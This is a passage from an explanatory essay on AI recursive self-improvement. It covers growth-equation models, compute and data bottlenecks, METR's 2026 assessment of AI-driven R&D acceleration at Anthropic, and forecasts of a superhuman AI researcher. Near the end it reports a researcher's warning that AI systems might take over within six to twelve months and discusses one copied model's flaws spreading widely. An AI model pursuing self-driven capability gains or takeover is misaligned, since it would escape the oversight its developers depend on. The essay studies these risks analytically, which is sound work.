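| 6 | 64 | 15 | 27 | 59 |
| 9 | 512 | 17 | 40.5 | 150 |

The three cases start out alike. The fastest reaches an eightfold improvement less than eight months before the slowest, a gap that normal variation in research could easily hide. By a 512-fold improvement, the gap has grown to eleven years.

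In the accelerating case, as in the speed explosion, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months (4.5/(1 − 0.76)). That is less than two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must eventually fail, and the 17-month figure holds only if it fails after the ninth doubling.

### Where the estimates of r come from

The values of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. From earlier studies, they took the average rate at which software in each field had become more efficient. They then used a statistical method that starts with a wide range of possible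 values for λ and β and gives more weight to those that fit these data.

Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, they give a 90% chance that r is between about 1.07 and 3.21. The corresponding ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress fades. On this evidence acceleration is more likely than not, but only if the equation is right and no factor outside it slows progress.

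A λ of 1.40 is surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that economists keep λ at 1 or below, since people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill agree that such values are unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β precisely as separate values, and hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable.

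The timetable may be wrong even if the ratio is right. If both numbers are halved, to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, r stays the same but λ − β falls to 0.195. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, so a tenfold rise in pace requires about 17 doublings and takes 32 months instead of 17 months. Software would also have to become about 130,000 times better. It may not have that much room to improve, because Davidson and colleagues estimated only a 100,000-fold gap between the computing needed to train a top AI and the computing a human uses to learn.

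The high λ also leads to absurd results when labour jumps suddenly. If a company replaced its researchers with a thousand times as many AIs of equal ability, the equation would multiply the pace by 1,000^1.4, or about 16,000, and software quality would double in twelve minutes. Ho and Whitfill explain that this can't happen because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists tested the equation on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows how well it works at a hundred times that rate.

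#### Biases in the data

Compute grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from having more chips. For example, the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, improves performance only a little unless training uses a lot of compute. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower than the data suggest.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of this problem. Suppose capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, they add nothing until someone buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers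 because they expected to have larger computers. If they couldn't get more chips, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small computers. This is plausible, but no leading developer has had to try it.

Counting papers causes errors in both directions. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of distinct authors, but either count is only a rough measure of labour. *Residual connections*, links that let data skip some layers of a network, came to language models largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind those models. The estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tool use, and including them would raise r.

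To avoid counting papers, Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software improved about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of 3 by the logarithm of 3.2 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

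The result depends heavily on how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The highest comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Several cover only *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest phase of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. The last column of this table shows the result of the same calculation for each rate, with growth in OpenAI's research input held at 3.2-fold.

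| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Time to double | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 20 months | 0.35 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Pretraining in general | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 0.96 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1.1 |
| Rate in Chan and colleagues' example | 6.3-fold | 4.5 months | 1.6 |
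| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.0 |

A faster rate shortens the first doubling and also raises r. The higher estimates therefore suggest that an explosion is more likely and would be faster, while the lower ones suggest that software alone would not cause one.

### Experiments need chips

The argument so far covers labour but not computing power, which AI researchers need because they test most ideas by training trial models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If a company multiplies its researchers but keeps the same chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

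How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which research input is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is compute for experiments and L is labour. With K fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The exponent of 1/3 on labour divides every estimate of r by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central values below 1. Even the tenfold rate in the table gives an r of 0.67. In Chan and colleagues' example, the effective λ drops from 1.40 to 0.47, and each doubling takes about 1.46 times as long as the last. An explosion would then need an uncorrected r above 3, which is near the top of the range for language models.

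Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. They compiled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of an economic model. In the basic version, compute and labour were *substitutes*, so a company with enough researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Ho and Whitfill report that the two were very strong *complements* in the "frontier experiments" version, which accounts for the size of the leading models of the day. This means that more of one achieves little without more of the other.

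Suppose a company has enough chips to run ten experiments a year at the scale of its best model. It finds an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train that model, and it uses the compute it saves to train a better one. If experiments have to match the new model's scale to be informative, the company can still run only ten a year, even though it has twice as many AI researchers waiting for the results. But if experiments at the old scale remain informative, it can run twenty.

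The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what happens at large scale. Scaling laws show that they sometimes can, and a bigger research workforce might find better ways to predict this. But some improvements that work in small models fail in large ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Testing at the largest scale would require the computing power needed for a leading model, which few organisations have.

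Complements limit a speed-up, but the limit can still be high. Tom Davidson of Forethought works through a common formula for this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With equal weights on labour and compute, the formula is

research input = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is negative for complements. At ρ = −0.2, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and research input approaches (½)^(−5) × K, which is 32 times K. Davidson's own figure is a factor of about 30. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could therefore speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. A thirtyfold jump would still compress years of progress into months. It would not last, because ideas would go on getting harder to find while research input stayed at its ceiling.

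### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI also learns from data, and the internet isn't growing fast enough to keep supplying it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little text to support even the present pace. People can also write example answers for an AI to imitate, but this gets harder once the AI is better at the task than they are.

Developers have found a partial way around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from automatic checks of the results. The same method suits much AI research, because an AI can change a program, run it and measure whether it got faster. It suits biology much less, because a laboratory experiment may take weeks and give ambiguous results.

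Cunningham and colleagues infer that self-improvement might speed up only *narrow* capabilities, those that help to optimise AI systems, and not *broad* ones. An AI might become excellent at reducing the cost of training but remain mediocre at running a company. I find this more likely than an even advance across all fields. It is only mildly reassuring, because breaking into a computer, like optimising AI systems, gives quick and unambiguous feedback.

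Some parts of AI research may be impossible to automate, in which case Amdahl's law limits the gain. If AI can improve only the steps that use half of a training run's computing, the run cannot become more than twice as efficient. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no programmer can more than double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the easy part is nearly perfect and is then limited by the hard part.

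The reply to the bottleneck argument is that fewer tasks resist automation as AI gets better. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. The model shows that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent explosive growth. Whether they will is unknown, since nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

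### The length of each generation

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for its successor to finish training. Ord calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the *generation time*. The growth equation omits this delay by treating every improvement as immediately available for further research.

Ord works out what changes when improvements arrive in steps. Software quality can then reach infinity in a finite time only if the lengths of the generations add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generations that are each half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion, meet the first condition. Generations lasting 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't meet it, because their total length grows without limit even though each is shorter than the last. If generations have any minimum length, quality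 can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

A minimum generation length doesn't prevent acceleration, though. If the company in the 17-month example could upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months, nine doublings would take about 27 months with the same λ and β. The first generation would multiply the software's quality by about 1.4 and the ninth by about 3.5, so the gains per generation would keep growing. In the hardware speed explosion, a fixed manufacturing delay led to steady growth because each generation brought only one doubling.

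Developers may also be able to shorten the wait for better models. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so each generation could take less time than the last. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

Ord doubts that such methods can bring generation times close to zero. An AI needs only seconds to rewrite its *scaffold*, the ordinary program that directs a model and connects it to tools. But changes to the scaffold alone would soon stop producing gains. Better pretraining takes months, and a new technology for printing chips can take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly start at the steady pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened each generation, settle at a much faster steady pace when generations could get no shorter, and then level off near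 some limit.

### Acceleration without infinity

Cunningham and colleagues separate two ideas that the growth equation runs together:

- **Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.
- **An intelligence explosion**, in their strict mathematical sense, means that AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time.

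Acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% rise in software quality raises the speed of improvement, dA/dt, by more than 1%. In the fully automated model, that speed rises by 1 + λ − β percent, which is more than 1% when r is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a version that works before automation is complete. They multiply three responses: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. Using company data, they roughly calculate that the product is below 1 so far but rising.

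Ord shows that accelerating growth need not lead to infinity. In the growth equation it does, for any r above 1, but this follows from the particular formula. If dA/dt were A × log A, software quality would grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. Similarly, if growth were 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be accelerating, but continuing the pattern would never lead to infinity.

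Reaching infinity can also be less dramatic than it sounds. One measure of reliability is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite when the error rate falls to zero, even if the system is only perfect at one kind of task. Ord makes the same point about a popular measure of AI progress, the length of task that AI can complete. An infinite length would mean perfect reliability on the tasks in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

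Acceleration can also stop. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond what physics and mathematics allow. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't continue, since returns may change later. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but the size of that explosion depends on how much software can improve before r falls below 1.

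### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that its best-known philosophical defenders, Chalmers and Bostrom, haven't provided it.

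He argues that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But the same history also supports the other side. That increase is just over four doublings of research effort, while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r was around 5. This is close to the figure Davidson and colleagues cite for chips, and like theirs, it overstates what extra thinking alone would achieve. A workforce of fixed size slows down as ideas get harder to find, but in the automated loop the workforce grows with each improvement. Diminishing returns therefore stop the loop only if β is larger than λ, and the evidence on that is mixed.

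Thorstad also argues that growth runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. Physical limits do exist, but we can't conclude much from them without knowing where they are. A limit a thousand times above today's software would leave room for all nine doublings in the 17-month example. The bottleneck argument is stronger. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a shortage of chips is enough to make the software loop fade, whatever the value of r.

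Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear improvements in performance. Ord replies that the same progress can be linear or exponential depending on which reasonable scale is used. Chess ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but also the claim he attacks, since "orders of magnitude more intelligent" means little without a specified scale.

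Thorstad seems right that the singularity hypothesis, as he states it, goes beyond the evidence. Most AI researchers don't expect such fast progress either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

However, software self-improvement could be dangerous even if the hypothesis is false. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, every year would bring a decade's worth of new capabilities. Even a loop with r below 1 could begin with such a burst, because replacing a few thousand human researchers with a far larger AI workforce would speed up progress immediately, before harder problems slowed it down.

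## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave eleven weeks of access to its internal records to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's rate of improvement had roughly doubled and attributes most of the increase to AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence before publication, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

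Many of the other figures in this debate measure how much research work AI does or how much faster researchers work, rather than how much faster AI improves. AI can do a large share of the work without making each researcher much faster, and even a large gain in researchers' speed may not make AI improve much sooner.

### How 80% of the code can mean 6% more progress

Suppose that writing code takes 30% of researchers' working time. AI takes over 80% of the coding and does it ten times as fast. That covers 24% of the working time, so by Amdahl's law the researchers speed up by a factor of

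1 / (0.76 + 0.024) ≈ 1.28

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the speedup factor would be only 1.43, because choosing ideas and interpreting results would take as long as before.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips grows as it did before, software improves √1.28 ≈ 1.13 times as fast. AI also gets better because companies train it with more compute. If software and training compute each used to supply half of the progress, and only software has sped up, overall progress is ½ + ½ × 1.13 ≈ 1.06 times as fast as before. A 6% change would be too small to notice amid the usual variation in scores on *benchmarks*, the standard tests of AI ability.

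In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works through the same steps in reverse. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. If AI as a whole improves twice as fast and training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two and a half to three times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, researchers' output must then rise by the square of that factor.

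| | If AI writes 80% of the code | If AI improves twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of researchers | 1.28 times | 9 times |
| Software progress | 1.13 times | 3 times |
| AI progress overall | 1.06 times | 2 times |

Amdahl's law implies that researchers can work nine times as fast only if AI speeds up at least eight-ninths of what they do. A real doubling would therefore mean that AI was speeding up almost every part of the job.

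Cotra's own range for the increase in labour is a factor of about four to nine, because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI. She then raises the figure to roughly ten because AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the doubled pace, as faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and the human workforce grows no faster than before.

### How much of the work AI does

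Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The amount of code is a poor measure of work, because a model may use more lines than a person would for the same job, or write programs that no engineer would have thought worth the time.

In September Anthropic published a more demanding measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result would be too high if those models overrate AI's part.

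Even taken at face value, 26% is too little to explain a doubling. If that part of the work used to take 26% of the time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of any larger gain has to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR much the same, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

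OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The trade publication Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed a person to step in. But OpenAI also wrote in a blog post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today."

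Both companies were judging their own systems. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) used outside judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to assess the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. Still, the test shows that agents can complete all the technical work without producing research that experts accept, a gap that the share of code doesn't measure.

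None of these tests shows how much AI helps the people who use it. The Decoder makes this point about METR's *expenditure horizon*, a measure of when AI agents become more expensive than humans. The measure helps show what AI can do alone, but finding out how much AI speeds up researchers would require comparing the same researchers working with and without it.

### How much faster researchers work

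METR (2026) attempted such a comparison with software developers. Developers increasingly expected AI to help them a great deal, which affected who took part and which tasks they brought, so the study missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the problem worse. It concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound, and that the problem would grow as AI improved. The developers who rely on AI most are the most important to include, but they also have the most to lose by working without it.

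Asking people is easier but unreliable. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also pointed out that Anthropic had asked whether AI could automate research completely, but had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up a great deal before then.

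By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is different from the company's. For example, staff may plan experiments faster but still have to wait for chips to run them on.

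Cotra finds it surprising how well the 12 in the polls agrees with her own figure of about ten, but the agreement is less impressive because reasonable changes to her assumptions give figures from 6 to 27. If software used to supply two-thirds of progress instead of half, researchers need to work only about 6 times as fast to double overall progress. If labour counts for a third of research input, as in the middle case that Ho and Whitfill considered, they need to work 27 times as fast to triple software progress.

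### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR avoided much of this difficulty by measuring the models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained and ran its systems, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff, though some especially sensitive topics were off limits. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in this kind of measurement spent a lot of time collecting data and commenting on the analysis. Their help made the work possible, but it also meant that METR saw much of the evidence from the company's perspective.

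The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so researchers can keep comparing models after the best ones have answered nearly everything in the older tests. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's models from before October 2025 and another to those that followed. The second was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It rises about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before.

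The answer depends largely on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The company had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times without the newest models in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval alone would suggest. Most of the staff on the project believe that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the team still disagree. Before seeing the data, METR had reason to doubt that there would be a clear acceleration, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on compute.

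#### Was AI the cause?

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but the rate of growth has not increased. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers the other obvious causes. A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but none of them explains why it has lasted so long.

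METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it stresses that this is uncertain. On the simplest reading, the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is a large effect, but a little less than a doubling.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, along with most of the other evidence METR found informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms. It admits that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should for a question this important. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

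METR gives three reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks. The AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve fastest on those tasks. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have recently risen further and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

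METR also found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is its weakest finding. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been approaching the same figure for months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading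 indicators in the private version, and wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, use it to define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic crosses the threshold if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research. By then, Anthropic intends to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own development process.

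In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By early November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

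METR's estimate conflicts with the September finding less than it first appears. METR had newer models and compared the present with an average earlier period, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest earlier period. If AI supplied only 80% of the acceleration, "about twice as fast" and "no doubling attributable to AI" can both be true. Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, since its second condition requires only a plausible link to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, but agrees with Anthropic that they posed little risk of catastrophe. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the company's acceleration is above or below a factor of two.

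Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full.

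The argument about the road map is reasonable, but it leaves the public dependent on a company with a large financial interest in the answer. Investors may pay more for shares in a company that improves twice as fast as it used to. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

### Reasons for doubt

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September 2026 before METR had published, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had made no headway on tests built from real research tasks. This objection is serious because such tasks are closer to actual research than most of the benchmarks that companies report. If AI were becoming a much better researcher, its scores on them should rise.

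One reply is that these tests measure what AI does by itself, while at Anthropic the gain seems to come mostly from AI assisting people. AI can save researchers a great deal of time even if it can't finish a project alone. But if so, the loop still depends on human researchers, who can't be copied and whose numbers grow slowly, so the present acceleration is weak evidence that a fully automated loop would work.

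Naam also had to rely on public information. Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no change in the rate of progress, can explain the record of released models. Todd had raised this possibility soon after that release, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos was only one data point, and it might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR's later data count against a jump alone, since the unreleased models continue along the steeper line.

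A jump together with a smaller acceleration is also possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well, so progress speeds up even in this sceptical version. dprkay also suspects that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 are variants of models that Anthropic had already released, in which case they add less evidence than two independent models would. This is an informal exercise, with graphs that Claude drew, and deserves much less weight than METR's analysis. It does show how much the answer depends on which models we include and where we let the line bend.

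The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas object that each unit of AI progress is getting more expensive. If a company makes progress twice as fast but spends four times as much on research, each unit costs twice as much, and the faster pace lasts only as long as investors keep paying for it. The objection still applies despite METR's finding about training compute, because a company also needs chips and money to run AI agents for its researchers.

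However, progress can be fast even when research takes more and more effort. Chips kept improving for decades although the research behind them needed ever more people. The objection is therefore stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026. It implies that the acceleration will fade unless AI reduces the effort research takes faster than harder ideas increase it, a balance that r represents in the growth model.

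Nobody has yet shown that the acceleration extends beyond one company or beyond tasks that are easy to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) partly fill the first gap in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. They evaluated publicly available models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The measurement problem weakens the evidence both for and against an acceleration, since a test that the best models have outgrown can hide an acceleration as easily as a slowdown.

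### Forecasts after the report

METR's findings surprised people who follow the field closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, but it had expected the benchmark trends to slow down, if anything. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given what happened instead about a 4% chance.

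The group revised its forecasts in November, in an update that Mowshowitz quotes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system able to take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. All of the forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They also calculate that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the original scenario.

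Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, went further and warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, when it is only one possibility.

These revisions are not independent. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the largest influence on its new forecasts, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all helped Cotra with her article about the report. If the hidden evidence turns out to be weaker than METR judged, most of the new forecasts will move back together. The forecasters also disagree with many critics about how much *research taste*, the ability to choose promising ideas, will hold AI back. They think people are still needed mainly for their better taste, and that this need will mostly disappear once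 AI catches up. The two rejected papers suggest that AI's taste had not caught up by the summer of 2026.

Predicting an explosion from a doubled pace also requires a separate argument. Cotra says that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But compounding is hard to detect early on. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, its index will rise by about 15 points in six months and 29 in a year. If the pace instead doubles again each time the index gains as much as it used to in two years, the index will rise by about 18 points in six months and 50 in a year.

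## What can many copies of one AI achieve?

People still do part of the research at Anthropic, and the company can add more of them only by hiring. If an AI could do the whole job, a developer would need only twice as many chips to run twice as many researchers.

### What copying adds to labour

Raising and educating a human expert takes about 25 years, and the next expert takes just as long, whereas a copy of an AI starts with all the original's knowledge.

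A copy can include the model's memory. A model's information about its current project is mostly text it has read or written, called its *context*, which a computer can duplicate as easily as the weights. A company could have one copy study a large program for a day, save its state, and start a thousand copies from that point, all familiar with the program. It could also pause a copy for months and restart it where it stopped, or return to an earlier saved state if the copy went wrong.

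One copy can share what it learns with the others by writing it down, which is quick but takes up room in the context of every copy that reads it. Or the developer can train the lesson into the weights and give the new weights to every copy, which takes longer but makes the lesson part of what they all know. Copies also don't resign, and the economist Phil Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI researchers would presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competing company.

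Another economist, Robin Hanson, wrote about copyable workers in 1994 and 2008. Sotala cites him for the claim that such workers could rapidly come to dominate large parts of the economy. When human engineers are scarce, their pay rises and stays high for years until more people finish training, but copies of an AI are available immediately. If an engineer earns $100 an hour and an equally good AI costs $20 an hour to run, companies would keep adding copies until the price of the work fell to about $20 an hour. Human engineers would have to accept that price or find other work. Since the best model is as easy to copy as the second best, one model might end up doing most of a profession's work, and any flaw in it would be repeated wherever it was used.

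A shortage of chips could slow this down. If there aren't enough chips to run a million new copies, companies will bid against each other for the existing ones, the cost of running a copy will rise, and much of the gain will go to whoever owns the chips.

Sotala pointed out that a person can be in only one place and do only one thing at a time. He thought that copies in constant contact might resemble the parts of one brain more than a group of colleagues, though he found it hard to estimate how much bandwidth this would take. Today's copies are closer to colleagues, because they mostly communicate by text, which has to leave out most of what the sender has read and tried.

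*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) defends a modern version of the society of agents. It calls the traditional image of a single, titanic mind almost certainly wrong, and looks to the major transitions of evolution for a better model. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026) is sceptical of the popular argument that groups of AI agents will become superintelligent because humans together can solve problems that no individual can. I think the comparison is weakest where the agents are copies, because human groups benefit from the differences between their members. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's copies of a model share far more of their biases than any two people do, but he expects developers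 to fix this eventually, since they can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce one company could run. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for inference to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count that as one researcher's working day. The division gives

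10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

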